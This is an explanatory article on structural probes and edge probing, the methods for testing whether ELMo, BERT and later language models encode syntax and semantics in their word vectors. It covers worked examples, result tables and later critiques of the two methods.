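# Structural probes and edge probing: finding linguistic structure in contextual word embeddings

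## Word vectors, parse trees and trained probes

Structural probes and edge probing are two methods for testing whether a neural network trained on plain text represents the grammar of the sentences it processes. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, recovered a sentence's grammatical tree from the distances between the vectors that a language model computes for its words. Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, measured how well a small classifier could label words and phrases in annotated sentences from such vectors alone. Both methods rely on a probe, a small model that researchers train on labelled examples to read a property off another model's vectors. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still count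 probes among the most widely used tools for analysing what a network represents.

### Contextual embeddings

A language model computes with numbers, so it has to turn each word into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Older methods such as word2vec and GloVe gave each word one fixed vector regardless of context, which works badly for words with several senses. In *Deep contextualized word representations*, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) found that the words with GloVe vectors close to that of "play", such as "game", "players" and "football", were mostly related to sport and hardly at all to theatre.

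A contextual embedding is the vector that a language model computes for a word in a particular sentence, and it changes with the surrounding words. Peters and colleagues, who introduced the ELMo model, took its vector for "play" in a sentence about a baseball fielder and searched a collection of text for the occurrence of the word with the nearest vector. They found it in a sentence that praised a young athlete's all-round play. When they started from a sentence about an actress signing up for a Broadway play, the nearest occurrence was in a sentence about actors and their roles.

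Such models compute their vectors in layers. Each layer takes the vectors from the layer below and produces a new one for every word. The vectors that one layer produces for a sentence are a representation of that sentence. ELMo has three layers. The bottom one builds a vector from the letters of the word and contains no information about its neighbours. The two above it are LSTMs, networks that move through a sentence word by word, updating a summary of the words so far. One set runs from left to right and another from right to left, and ELMo joins their outputs. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) built BERT at Google, with 12 layers in the smaller version and 24 in the larger one. In each layer, a word's vector can draw on the vectors of all the other words at once, on both sides. A single word in the larger BERT has 24 contextual embeddings, each 1,024 numbers long, so a researcher who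 wants to find grammar in them has to choose a layer or combine several.

Both models learned by predicting words. ELMo's forward half predicts the next word from those before it, and its backward half predicts the previous word from those after it. For BERT, Devlin and colleagues chose 15% of the word pieces in each passage at random, replaced most of them with a placeholder, and trained the model to predict the originals. They also trained it to tell whether one passage followed another in the source. BERT's training text was a corpus of books with 800 million words and the English Wikipedia with 2.5 billion. This text had no grammatical annotation, and neither ELMo nor BERT received parse trees as input or as targets.

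### Dependency trees

Why should guessing words lead a model to grammar at all? Hewitt's blog post on the work, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, offers this sentence:

*The chef who went to the store was out of food.*

In the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", the last six words also form a grammatical sentence, but a false one here, because it is the chef who lacks food. The next sentence is therefore likely to describe the chef stocking up and returning to the restaurant, and much less likely to describe the chef finding the shelves bare and trying another store. A model that links "was" to "chef" has an advantage in predicting what comes next. This makes it reasonable to look for grammar in the vectors, though a model might also predict well enough from cruder cues.

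Linguists record such links in a dependency tree. Every word except the root attaches to one other word, called its head. In this sentence the root is "was", and "chef" attaches to it. "Went" attaches to "chef" because "who went to the store" describes the chef. "To" attaches to "went", and "store" attaches to "to".

The tree distance between two words is the number of edges on the path between them. It is 1 from "chef" to "was" and 4 from "store" to "was", where the path runs through "to", "went" and "chef". Linear distance, which counts places in the word order, gives the opposite ranking because "store" is next to "was" and "chef" is six places away. A word's tree depth is the number of edges between it and the root. The depths for the sentence up to its main verb are as follows.

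| Word | Head | Tree depth | Linear distance from "was" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | chef | 2 | 7 |
| chef | was | 1 | 6 |
| who | went | 3 | 5 |
| went | chef | 2 | 4 |
| to | went | 3 | 3 |
| the | store | 5 | 2 |
| store | to | 4 | 1 |
| was | none (root) | 0 | 0 |

An English verb agrees in number with its subject, even when another noun is closer to it in the sentence. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", changing "chef" to "chefs" means "was" must become "were", but changing "store" to "stores" doesn't affect the verb. Hewitt and Manning give this as one reason to care about tree distance, because a verb is closer in the parse tree to its subject than to any noun between them.

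Given the tree distances between all pairs of words, one can reconstruct the undirected parse tree by joining every pair at distance 1. Tree depth then gives the direction of each edge, because the deeper of two joined words is the dependent and the other is its head.

Annotation schemes attach some words differently. A scheme that attached "store" directly to "went", and "to" to "store", would put "store" 3 edges from "was" instead of 4. Hewitt and Manning used the Stanford Dependencies scheme, and they see it as an advantage of distances that a model's vectors can differ from the scheme on such attachments and still encode roughly the same overall tree.

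### Probes and baselines

A person can't pick out subjects and verbs by looking at a vector of 1,024 numbers, so researchers train a probe to do it. Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017), in *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, set out the procedure for translation systems, and later work on language models kept it. They first trained the translation system, then froze it so that later steps could not change it. They ran annotated sentences through the frozen system and collected the vector of each word. They then trained a small classifier on these vectors to predict the annotation, for instance whether the word is a noun or a verb. Finally, they tested the classifier on sentences it had not been trained on.

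The simplest version is a linear probe. It multiplies a word's vector *h* by a matrix *W* and adds a vector *b*, which yields one score per possible label:

scores = *Wh* + *b*

The probe predicts the label with the highest score. Training adjusts only *W* and *b*. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, puts one or more hidden layers between the vector and the scores, so it can detect patterns that a weighted sum of the vector's numbers cannot capture. Belinkov and colleagues used an MLP with one hidden layer. They found that in two-layer translation systems, parts of speech were easier to predict from the lower layer than from the upper one, even though adding the upper layer improved the translations.

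*Probing Classifiers*, a critical review by Belinkov (2021), traces probing to studies of fixed word vectors from 2015. In *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?* (2016), Shi, Padhi and Knight tested whether a translation system learns the syntax of the source language as a by-product of its training. A year later, Belinkov and colleagues used probes to study part of speech and morphology.

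Belinkov gives the example of a probe that labels 87.8% of words correctly, and points out that nobody can say whether this is high or low without something to compare it with. Many English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe can tag parts of speech well with no knowledge of the sentence. Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, trained the same kind of linear probe on GloVe vectors and on ELMo vectors. On parts of speech in the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus of parsed English, GloVe scored 90.5 and ELMo's best layer 97.3. On a more demanding set of tags, which specify how each word combines with its neighbours, the scores were 71.6 and 93.3. A score of 90 from contextual embeddings would therefore be slightly below GloVe on the first task but far above it on the second.

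GloVe is a baseline in these comparisons, a simpler representation given to the same probe. The comparison is slightly loose because GloVe and ELMo learned from different text and GloVe does not build its vectors from letters, so context may not explain the whole gap. Tenney and colleagues instead used ELMo's bottom layer, which represents each word without its context. On parts of speech it scored 90.4, against 96.7 for the full model, so the word alone does not account for about six points. Another common baseline is a network with the same architecture and random weights. It mixes information from neighbouring words into each vector without having learned anything about language, and Belinkov notes that probes can still extract a significant amount of information from it.

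### What a score can answer

People have used probe scores to answer three different questions: whether a linguistic property can be predicted from the vectors, whether the score is due to the representation or to what the probe itself learned, and whether the model uses the property.

A probe that clearly beats a suitable baseline on new sentences is good evidence that the property can be read from the vectors. Failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because, as Liu and colleagues point out, the vectors may lack the information or the probe may be too simple to extract it. The choice of probe made a large difference in one of their tasks, which was to predict the type of phrase three levels above a word in its parse. On the same ELMo vectors, a linear probe scored 67.5, an MLP scored 78.8, and a probe that ran an LSTM over the vectors before making its prediction scored 85.0.

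But a gain of that size could also come largely from the probe rather than from ELMo. Given enough labelled sentences, a powerful probe might learn to parse by itself and take little from the vectors beyond the identity and order of the words. Liu and colleagues kept their main probes linear for this reason, to find out what is easy to extract. Others disagree with the preference for simple probes. Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information the vectors contain. The two sides are partly measuring different things, since information can be present in a vector and still be hard to extract. Hewitt and Liang had already proposed a direct check on the probe's own contribution in 2019, using control tasks that a probe can solve only by memorising.

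Even an ideal probe can't show whether the model uses the property it detects. The probe is trained on frozen vectors after the model has finished learning, and it plays no part in the model's predictions. BERT's vectors could mark "chef" as the subject of "was" even if BERT doesn't use that information to predict missing words. Barez and colleagues mention information left over from earlier processing that later layers never access, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that probes can succeed on vectors with no causal connection to the output. To find out whether the model uses a property, a researcher has to alter the vectors and check whether the model's predictions change. Neither of the two 2019 papers did this, so their results are evidence of what the vectors contain but don't show whether ELMo and BERT use it.

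### Labels given the structure, structure without labels

The two methods test for different parts of a grammatical analysis. In edge probing, the researcher gives the probe the structure, and the probe predicts the label. For the chef sentence, the probe would receive the vectors of "chef" and "was", two words already known to be linked, and would have to identify "chef" as the nominal subject. In other tasks, it receives the vectors of a whole phrase and predicts the phrase's type, or it receives the vectors of two expressions and predicts whether they refer to the same thing. The probe has no access to the vectors of other words, so if the right answer depends on the rest of the sentence, the contextual embeddings of the chosen words must already contain the information it needs.

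The structural probe gets the vectors of all eleven words, with no indication of which belong together. It applies the same linear map to every vector, chosen so that squared distances between the mapped vectors match tree distances as closely as possible. If the method works, "chef" ends up near "was" and "store" ends up far from it, even though "store" is closer to "was" in the sentence. The resulting tree shows that "chef" and "was" are neighbours but doesn't label the relation between them.

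Hewitt and Manning describe the two tasks as complementary, and Liu and colleagues make a similar distinction between predicting whether two words are linked and predicting how they are linked. Success at one task does not guarantee success at the other. Vectors might distinguish subjects from objects very well when the right pair of words is given but be of little use for finding that pair, or they might place "chef" close to "was" without encoding the grammatical role of "chef". The probes also differ in power. Hewitt and Manning used only a linear map, though they expected a deep network to parse more accurately. Tenney and colleagues used a two-layer MLP and relied on the narrow window around the chosen words to prevent it from computing the sentence's structure.

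## Recovering a parse tree with a structural probe

A structural probe is a single matrix, *B*. Hewitt and Manning fitted it to parsed sentences from the Penn Treebank, then applied it unchanged to new sentences. If the trees it recovers are mostly right, the language model must encode tree distance in much the same way across sentences.

### From word vectors to a tree

BERT splits some words into pieces and computes a vector for each piece, but the treebank has one entry per word. Hewitt and Manning averaged the vectors of a word's pieces to get a single vector *h* for the word. Averaging may lose information, so they regard their BERT scores as a lower bound.

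The probe's prediction for the tree distance between words *i* and *j* is

‖*B*(*hᵢ* − *hⱼ*)‖²

That is, subtract one vector from the other, multiply the result by *B*, square each number and add up the squares. Training adjusts *B* in small steps to bring these predictions closer to the true tree distances *d*(*i*, *j*). For a sentence of *n* words, the error to minimise is

(1/*n*²) Σ |*d*(*i*, *j*) − ‖*B*(*hᵢ* − *hⱼ*)‖²|

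where the sum runs over all pairs of words. A sentence of *n* words has *n*² pairs if each pair counts in both orders, and without the division long sentences would dominate the training.

Hewitt and Manning recovered a tree from the predicted distances by computing the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. Joining the pairs at distance 1 would not work because predicted distances are never exact. One way to build the minimum spanning tree is to start from any word and keep adding the shortest link from a connected word to an unconnected one. The result is scored by the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), the share of true tree edges that the recovered tree contains, ignoring punctuation.

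The links have no direction at this stage, so Hewitt and Manning trained a second matrix so that the squared length of a word's mapped vector, ‖*Bh*‖², would match the word's depth in the tree. The predicted depths give each link its direction, and the word with the smallest predicted depth is the root.

The sentence "dogs chase cats" illustrates the procedure, with invented vectors (1, 0, 2) for "dogs", (0, 0, 5) for "chase" and (0, 1, −1) for "cats". In its parse tree, the verb is the root and both nouns attach to it. Suppose that *B* drops the third number, which might record something unrelated to grammar, such as how common the word is.

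| Pair | Tree distance | Squared distance before *B* | Squared distance after *B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| chase–dogs | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| dogs–cats | 2 | 11 | 2 |
| chase–cats | 1 | 37 | 1 |

Before the mapping, the two shortest links are chase–dogs and dogs–cats, so the spanning tree has one of the two correct edges and UUAS is 50%. The errors for the three pairs add up to 9 + 9 + 36 = 54. Counting each pair in both orders doubles this to 108, and dividing by 3² gives 12. After the mapping, the error is 0 and the spanning tree is correct. The mapped vectors are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), with squared lengths 0, 1 and 1, which are the depths of "chase", "dogs" and "cats". In this example, one matrix gives both the distances and the depths, but Hewitt and Manning trained a separate matrix for each.

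### Why the distance is squared

Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better than plain ones but left open why. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) gave a geometric explanation in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*. They place the root at the origin and every other word one unit from its head, with each edge perpendicular to all the others. A path of *m* edges then consists of *m* perpendicular steps of length 1, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance between its ends is exactly *m*. The mapped vectors for "dogs chase cats" have this form. In the chef sentence, "store" would be at squared distance 4 from "was", or plain distance 2.

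Plain distance can't fit most trees, only those that form a simple chain. If a head has three dependents, each should be at distance 1 from the head and distance 2 from the other dependents. Two dependents can be that far apart only if the head is exactly halfway between them on a straight line. Once the first dependent is in place, the second and third must therefore be at the same point, although they should be 2 apart. The same problem arises for any word with three neighbours in the tree, such as "chef", which is linked to "The", "went" and "was".

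Two random directions in a space of many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and Coenen and colleagues showed that a tree built with random steps approximately satisfies the squared-distance rule. A network could therefore plausibly end up with such a layout, though this result isn't evidence that BERT builds its vectors this way.

### What the probe found in ELMo and BERT

Hewitt and Manning reported the following results in 2019. The last column is a rank correlation, which is higher when the predicted distances more accurately order the words of a sentence from near to far.

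| Representation | UUAS (%) | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right chain | 48.9 | 0.58 |
| ELMo layer 0 (no context) | 26.8 | 0.44 |
| Untrained network (Proj0) | 59.8 | 0.73 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 |
| BERT-base layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 |
| BERT-large layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 |
| BERT-large layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 |

The chain joins each word to the next, and its score shows that nearly half of the edges in this corpus link neighbouring words. A probe can therefore reach a UUAS close to 50 without any information about grammar. Proj0 passes ELMo's context-free vectors through an LSTM layer with random weights, so the 17-point gap between it and ELMo's layer 1 is the best measure of what training on word prediction added. The depth probe identified the root in 90.1% of sentences using vectors from BERT-large's layer 16, and in 64.4% using vectors from Proj0.

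Hewitt and Manning also limited the number of dimensions that *B* could map to. Accuracy stopped improving beyond 64 or 128 dimensions, out of 1,024 in BERT-large. The perpendicular construction needs one dimension per edge, so 64 would be enough for an exact tree of 65 words.

In the ideal geometry, two linked words are at squared distance 1, but Coenen and colleagues found averages in BERT-large from about 1.2 to 2.5, depending on the grammatical relation. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, found variation within a single relation too. They trained structural probes on 13 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and compared questions such as "What did she see him eat?", "What did she expect him to eat?" and "What did she think he ate?" The lower subject ("him" or "he") is one edge from its verb ("eat" or "ate") in all three. Compared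 with the first question, the predicted distance between them was longer in the second and shorter in the third, in every model and at most layers. The intervening "to" might explain the longer distance but not the shorter one, because the subject and verb are adjacent in both the first and third questions. Chen and Chin attribute the pattern to clause boundaries that dependency trees do not record. If they are right, the probe's distances contain grammatical information that was absent from the trees used to train it.

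The distances do not show which relation holds between two words. In *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024) used a polar probe, a linear map in which the distance between two words reflects their distance in the tree, and the direction from one to the other reflects the type of relation and which word is the head. It matched the structural probe's UUAS, and at layer 16 it recovered 70.2% of edges with the correct label and direction in BERT-large, 62.9% in Llama-2-7B and 60.6% in Mistral-7B.

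### A parser with the same matrix

*A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a special probe is needed when parsers already exist. It kept the matrix *B* and replaced only the loss, the quantity that training minimises, with a standard one from the parsing literature. This loss adds up the predicted distances along the edges of the true tree and subtracts the total for the minimum spanning tree, so it is zero when the two trees coincide. For "dogs chase cats", it would be 47 − 21 = 26 with the raw vectors and 0 with the mapped vectors. It would also be 0 if *B* put "dogs" at (1, 0) and "cats" at (−1, 0), on opposite sides of "chase". The squared distance between "dogs" and "cats" would then be 4 instead of 2, which counts as an error for the structural probe but does not change the parser's loss.

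On the final layer of a multilingual BERT, the parser had the higher UUAS in seven of nine languages, leading by 11.1 points in English. The structural probe scored higher on distance correlation in all nine. That advantage nearly disappeared when Hall Maudslay and colleagues replaced the raw distances with distances counted along the edges of each predicted tree. They tentatively recommended UUAS as the measure and concluded that the parser is the better tool for finding syntax.

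Hewitt and Manning had answered part of this in advance. When their reviewers pointed out that one could train a probe to find each word's head, as a parser does, Hewitt and Manning replied that they wanted to test "an extremely strict notion" of syntactic knowledge, in which the vectors encode the tree distance between every pair of words, linked or not. The parser can succeed by separating nearby words from distant ones, so its higher UUAS doesn't bear on that hypothesis. It does show that a linear map can recover more edges from BERT's vectors than the structural probe finds, so a low UUAS from the structural probe is weak evidence that the syntax is missing.

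### Nearby words

Hewitt and Manning cared about tree distance partly because of subject–verb agreement. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* shows four sentences in which BERT-large keeps the subject and verb close as more plural nouns come between them, but larger tests have been less favourable.

Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, trained structural and polar probes on layer 16 of BERT-large, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. They tested the probes on web text and on 80,000 generated sentences, which let them vary one property at a time. On web text, the probes were less likely to recover a link if the two words were far apart in the sentence or the head was deep in the tree. For heads at depth 10, the probes did about as well as the models' raw vectors without a mapping. In the generated sentences, adverbs separated the subject from its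 verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". A linear distance of three words lowered accuracy by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A single prepositional phrase also caused errors. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probes tended to link the verb to "cabinet" as well as to "keys", even though tree distance was meant to handle exactly this case. The errors were less severe in BERT, where each vector can draw on words to both the left and the right. Overall, the probes recovered syntactic links far more accurately than the raw vectors or a word-order baseline.

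Either the probe or the models may be at fault. Diego-Simón and colleagues note that most links in the training data join adjacent words, which biases the probe towards short links. They also mention that the models might encode syntax in a form that no linear map can capture, or represent some of the structure poorly.

Linear distance matters more for some relations than for others. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, scored each of 42 relations in the Penn Treebank separately, using BERT-base, DeBERTa, ModernBERT, GPT-2 and GPT-J. Fixed expressions such as "up to" were among the easiest to recover. One of the hardest was the link between a main verb and the verb of an adverbial clause, as in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven". Frequency does not explain the ranking, since adverbial clauses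 are about as common in the corpus as passive auxiliaries, which scored near the top.

Vigneaux and colleagues then tried to predict the 42 scores from three properties of each relation: the typical linear distance between its words, the spread of those distances, and the diversity of the words that serve as its head. These properties explained 73.6% of the variation between relations for BERT-base and between 61% and 75% for the other four models. Longer distances and more diverse heads were associated with lower scores in all five models.

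To check whether this pattern comes from the treebank or the scoring method, Vigneaux and colleagues tested a version of RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT, that other researchers had trained on sentences with shuffled word order. Its best UUAS was 9.3%, and the effect of linear distance almost disappeared. The pattern therefore depends on what a model learns from ordered text, although a comparison of 42 relations can't establish its cause.

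### Familiar words

The effect of head diversity suggests that the probes depend partly on which words a sentence contains. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, had tested this directly with nonsense in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". They trained probes on ordinary web text, then replaced the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the test sentences with invented words of the same grammatical form, drawn from a stock of 1,361. "The dogs chase the cats" would become something like "The blorks skelf the thrunts", which has the same parse tree. A probe that relied on syntax alone should do equally well on the original and altered sentences.

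All the probes did worse. UUAS for the version with the parser's loss fell by an average of 15.4 points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, but BERT was still 20.4 points ahead of a baseline that combined fixed word vectors with word positions. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell scored the structural probe on distance correlation instead, and compared it with a baseline that ignores the words and predicts the most common tree for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 dropped slightly below the left-to-right chain.

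Hall Maudslay and Cotterell concluded that the probes use cues from meaning as well as syntax. They drew no conclusion about BERT itself, because a probe fitted to ordinary sentences might fail on nonsense even if the vectors still encoded the tree. Their substitution also removed some grammatical information, since an invented verb doesn't show whether it takes an object. In addition, models like BERT tend to split unfamiliar words into pieces, and Hall Maudslay and Cotterell used only the vector of the first piece. Some of the drop may come from these side effects.

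The result seems at odds with another finding by Diego-Simón and colleagues. The probes recovered a word's links almost equally well however predictable the word was from the words before it. They took this as a sign that probes should cope better with nonsensical sentences than with long or deep links.

The two findings are compatible because a real word is still familiar when it is unpredictable in context. Even if "teapot" appears in an unexpected place, a model has been trained on many other uses of the word and can give it a vector much like those of other nouns. It has had no such training on "blork". The comparisons also differed, since Diego-Simón and colleagues compared links between real words, while Hall Maudslay and Cotterell compared real words with invented ones.

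The work on head diversity fits with both. Vigneaux and colleagues used a measure of diversity that counts similar words as partly the same. Each doubling of the effective number of different heads went with a score about 8 points lower for BERT-base, while the diversity of the dependents had no comparable effect. A single linear map can more easily capture a relation whose heads all have similar vectors than one whose heads are scattered, and invented words may fall outside the region that the map was fitted to. On this reading, the probes can handle surprising words as long as the words are familiar, so their scores measure something less abstract than syntax in the linguist's sense. Sentences like Noam Chomsky's "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously", which combine familiar words into nonsense, would test this well, since the probes should lose much less accuracy on them than on "Jabberwocky".

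## Labelling words and phrases with edge probing

Edge probing treats each annotation as a labelled edge in a graph over spans, which are stretches of the sentence. The probe receives the spans and predicts the label.

### From two spans to a label

Tenney and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the spans "eat" and "strawberry ice cream". The task is to predict the semantic role of "strawberry ice cream", meaning its part in the event. The correct label is A1, which marks the thing the action affects. The eater would be labelled A0.

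The probe first shrinks each word's vector *e* to 256 numbers with a linear map. It has separate maps for the two spans, so it can extract different information from the verb and from the phrase. It then merges the vectors within each span by attention pooling. From each vector it computes a score *z*, converts the scores into positive weights *a* that add up to 1, and takes the weighted sum:

*r* = Σ *aᵢeᵢ*, where *aᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*) / Σ exp(*zⱼ*)

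If the weights for "strawberry", "ice" and "cream" were 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, the vector for the phrase would mostly reflect "cream". "Eat" is a single word, so its weight is 1. The probe joins the two vectors end to end and passes the resulting 512 numbers to a two-layer MLP, which gives a separate probability for each of the 66 role labels. Each label is an independent yes/no decision because some tasks allow several correct labels at once.

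With 66 labels and one right answer, a probe that always answered no would be correct on 65 of 66 decisions. Tenney and colleagues therefore report F1, which combines precision *P*, the share of yes answers that are right, with recall *R*, the share of correct labels that the probe finds:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If a probe assigns 100 labels, 90 of them correctly, and misses 30 others that it should have assigned, its precision is 0.9, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 score is about 82 out of 100.

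With context-free vectors, "Mary pushed John" and "John pushed Mary" give the probe the same input for the spans "pushed" and "John", so it can't distinguish whether John pushed or was pushed. If a probe on contextual embeddings gets both sentences right, the information that distinguishes them must come from the embeddings.

Tenney and colleagues covered eight types of task: parts of speech, phrase types, dependency relations, types of named entity (such as person or organisation), semantic roles, coreference (whether two expressions refer to the same thing), semantic proto-roles (properties such as whether someone who pushes something is aware of doing so) and relations between nouns (such as cause and effect). They used two datasets for proto-roles and two for coreference. The second coreference set contains Winograd sentences, such as "Characters entertain audiences because they want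 people to be happy", in which readers can't tell from grammar alone who "they" are.

### The results in 2019

The table gives F1 scores for most of the tasks. For the full models, the probe used a weighted sum of all the layers, with weights that it learned for each task.

| Task | ELMo, no context | ELMo, full | BERT-large, no context | BERT-large, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase types | 69.1 | 84.6 | 69.0 | 87.0 |
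| Dependency relations | 80.4 | 93.9 | 80.2 | 95.4 |
| Semantic roles | 74.1 | 90.1 | 76.5 | 92.3 |
| Coreference, OntoNotes | 75.3 | 84.0 | 75.7 | 91.4 |
| Coreference, Winograd | 54.3 | 53.5 | 53.0 | 61.4 |
| Proto-roles, SPR1 | 80.1 | 84.8 | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| Proto-roles, SPR2 | 82.1 | 83.1 | 81.6 | 84.1 |
| Relations between nouns | 55.7 | 77.8 | 56.2 | 82.4 |
| Average of all tasks | 75.4 | 84.4 | 75.2 | 87.3 |

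The Winograd scores are the least certain. Their margin of error is about ±3 points, or about ±6 for BERT-large, whose individual runs ranged from the mid-50s to the high 60s. ELMo's loss is too small to be meaningful, and BERT-large's gain is only suggestive.

Tenney and colleagues concluded that context helps more with syntax than with semantics. In semantic role labelling, for example, context improved ELMo's score by 19.0 points on core roles such as A0 and A1, which are closely tied to subject and object, but by only 8.8 on roles such as purpose and cause, which depend more on meaning.

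The largest gain, however, was 22 points on relations between nouns, a task meant to require semantic reasoning. Tenney and colleagues suspected that single words reveal many of the answers, since a sentence containing "caused" probably describes a cause and its effect. When they added an unordered list of the sentence's words to the context-free baseline, it achieved more than 70% of ELMo's gain, so this exception is weak evidence that ELMo encodes semantics.

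Coreference is harder to reconcile with the conclusion that context helps more with syntax than with semantics. On OntoNotes coreference, BERT-large gained 15.7 points over its own context-free vectors, slightly more than the 15.2 it gained on dependency relations. The conclusion fits ELMo better than BERT-large, but it holds even for BERT-large on proto-roles, where the gains were 6.2 and 2.5 points. The proto-role datasets have only a few thousand training examples each, which may have lowered the scores. But the dataset for relations between nouns is about the same size, so a lack of data can't fully explain the small gains.

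### How much comes from neighbouring words

A gain from context could come from the whole sentence or only from neighbouring words. To find out which, Tenney and colleagues gave the probe ELMo's context-free vectors for each word and the words around it. A window of one word on each side closed 72% of the average gap between the context-free vectors and full ELMo, and two words on each side closed 79%. The wider window matched full ELMo on phrase types but closed less of the gap on coreference, proto-roles and the less central semantic roles. ELMo's gain on these tasks is smaller, but a larger share of it comes from distant words.

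ELMo's F1 on dependency relations also fell much more slowly than the windowed probes' as the two words got farther apart. It was only 7 points lower when eight words separated the pair than when the two were adjacent. In a separate test, Tenney and colleagues replaced all of ELMo's weights above the bottom layer with random ones. This random network still beat the context-free vectors, but the learned weights accounted for over 70% of the full model's gain over those vectors.

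Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, questioned whether any of these comparisons reveal linguistic structure. They trained a probe to identify a word's neighbours from that word's vector alone, choosing from 8,282 words. With vectors from the best layers of BERT-base, it identified the next word 62.3% of the time and the previous word 51.2% of the time. For words two and three places away, the figures were 24.2% and 14.7%. The vectors in a span therefore also carry information about the words around it, so a probe given only those vectors could recover the neighbouring words and learn the labelling task from them, as an ordinary classifier would.

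Kunz and Kuhlmann call this the context-only hypothesis and argue that the usual baselines can't rule it out. Even a comparison with a randomly weighted network isn't enough, because training may only have taught the real model to store the neighbouring words more faithfully. ELMo's advantage on distant pairs counts against a narrow version of the hypothesis, since the windowed probe had exact information about the nearest words and still did worse. But ELMo's vectors may also contain traces of words beyond the window.

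In their other experiment, Kunz and Kuhlmann found that, with up to 1,024 training examples, a probe for dependency relations did better on BERT's context-free layer than on layer 6, the best layer on the full data. This is harder to reconcile with the view that BERT supplies ready-made grammar, because its contextual embeddings should then help most when the probe has few examples to learn from. Kunz and Kuhlmann suggest that a probe with little data relies on memorising frequent words such as "the", which are easier to recognise in context-free vectors.

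### Comparing layers

Language software used to work as a pipeline in which one program tagged the parts of speech, another parsed the sentence, and later ones assigned semantic roles and resolved coreference. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) used edge probing to test whether BERT's layers follow the same order.

One of their two measures comes from the weights that a probe learns when it can use every layer. If *s*(ℓ) is the weight of layer ℓ and the weights add up to 1, the average layer, or centre of gravity, is Σ ℓ·*s*(ℓ). This shows where the probe finds the most useful vectors, but not how many layers it needs to answer correctly.

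For that they trained a series of probes, starting with layer 0 only and adding one layer at a time. The gain from layer ℓ is Δ(ℓ) = Score(ℓ) − Score(ℓ − 1), and the expected layer is the average layer number weighted by these gains:

expected layer = Σ ℓ·Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ), summed from layer 1 upwards

Suppose the scores at layers 0 to 3 are 80, 88, 92 and 93. The gains are 8, 4 and 1, and the expected layer is (1×8 + 2×4 + 3×1) / 13 = 19/13, or about 1.5. This calculation does not count the 80 points available without context, but a late drop in score has a large effect. If a fourth layer lowered the score to 91, its gain would be −2 and the expected layer would fall to 11/11 = 1, even though the earlier scores were unchanged. Tenney, Das and Pavlick saw scores fall in the last one or two layers of BERT, which they attributed to overfitting.

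Linguistic information appeared across BERT's layers in the order of the traditional language-processing pipeline: parts of speech came first, then phrase types, dependency relations, semantic roles and coreference. The general order was the same in BERT-base and BERT-large, at similar depths relative to the size of the network. Proto-roles and relations between nouns had no clear location, because their scores improved gradually across nearly all the layers.

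The order is an average, and individual sentences can depart from it. In a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked Toronto in the playoffs", probes on the lower layers labelled "Toronto" as a place. On higher layers, after the probes had identified "Toronto" as the target of "smoked", the label changed to organisation, which is correct for a team.

### Objections to the pipeline

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) reanalysed these results in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* and judged the claim "at best, inconclusive". The expected layer correlated very strongly with the pipeline order (*r* = 0.93), but the centre of gravity correlated only weakly (*r* = 0.32), and with eight tasks a correlation that weak could easily be chance. It may be weak partly because the tasks included proto-roles and relations between nouns, which Tenney, Das and Pavlick had already described as spread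 across layers.

More seriously, the largest single gain came within the first four layers for every task, and at layer 1 for six of the eight. Differences in the expected layer therefore depend heavily on small gains much higher up. Niu and colleagues also object to averaging layer numbers, because the numbers give the order of the layers but don't measure the distance between them. They consider the data equally compatible with surface, syntactic and semantic information being present in parallel through all the layers, with the semantic information spread more evenly.

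Niu and colleagues then built their own probe, which chooses both layers and words separately for each sentence. On ten other tasks, simple properties such as sentence length were found lower in the network, but syntactic and semantic tasks were almost inseparable. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the "semantic" tasks included tense and the number of the subject, which Niu and colleagues agree are arguably grammatical.

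The order also depends on the choice of test sentences. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, sorted the test examples by context length, the distance from the first to the last word that the label concerns. For dependency relations, semantic roles, coreference and relations between nouns, the expected layer rose as they included longer examples. At equal lengths, dependency relations had a lower expected layer than named entities, but the order reversed when they compared dependencies of nine words or more with entities of three to five words.

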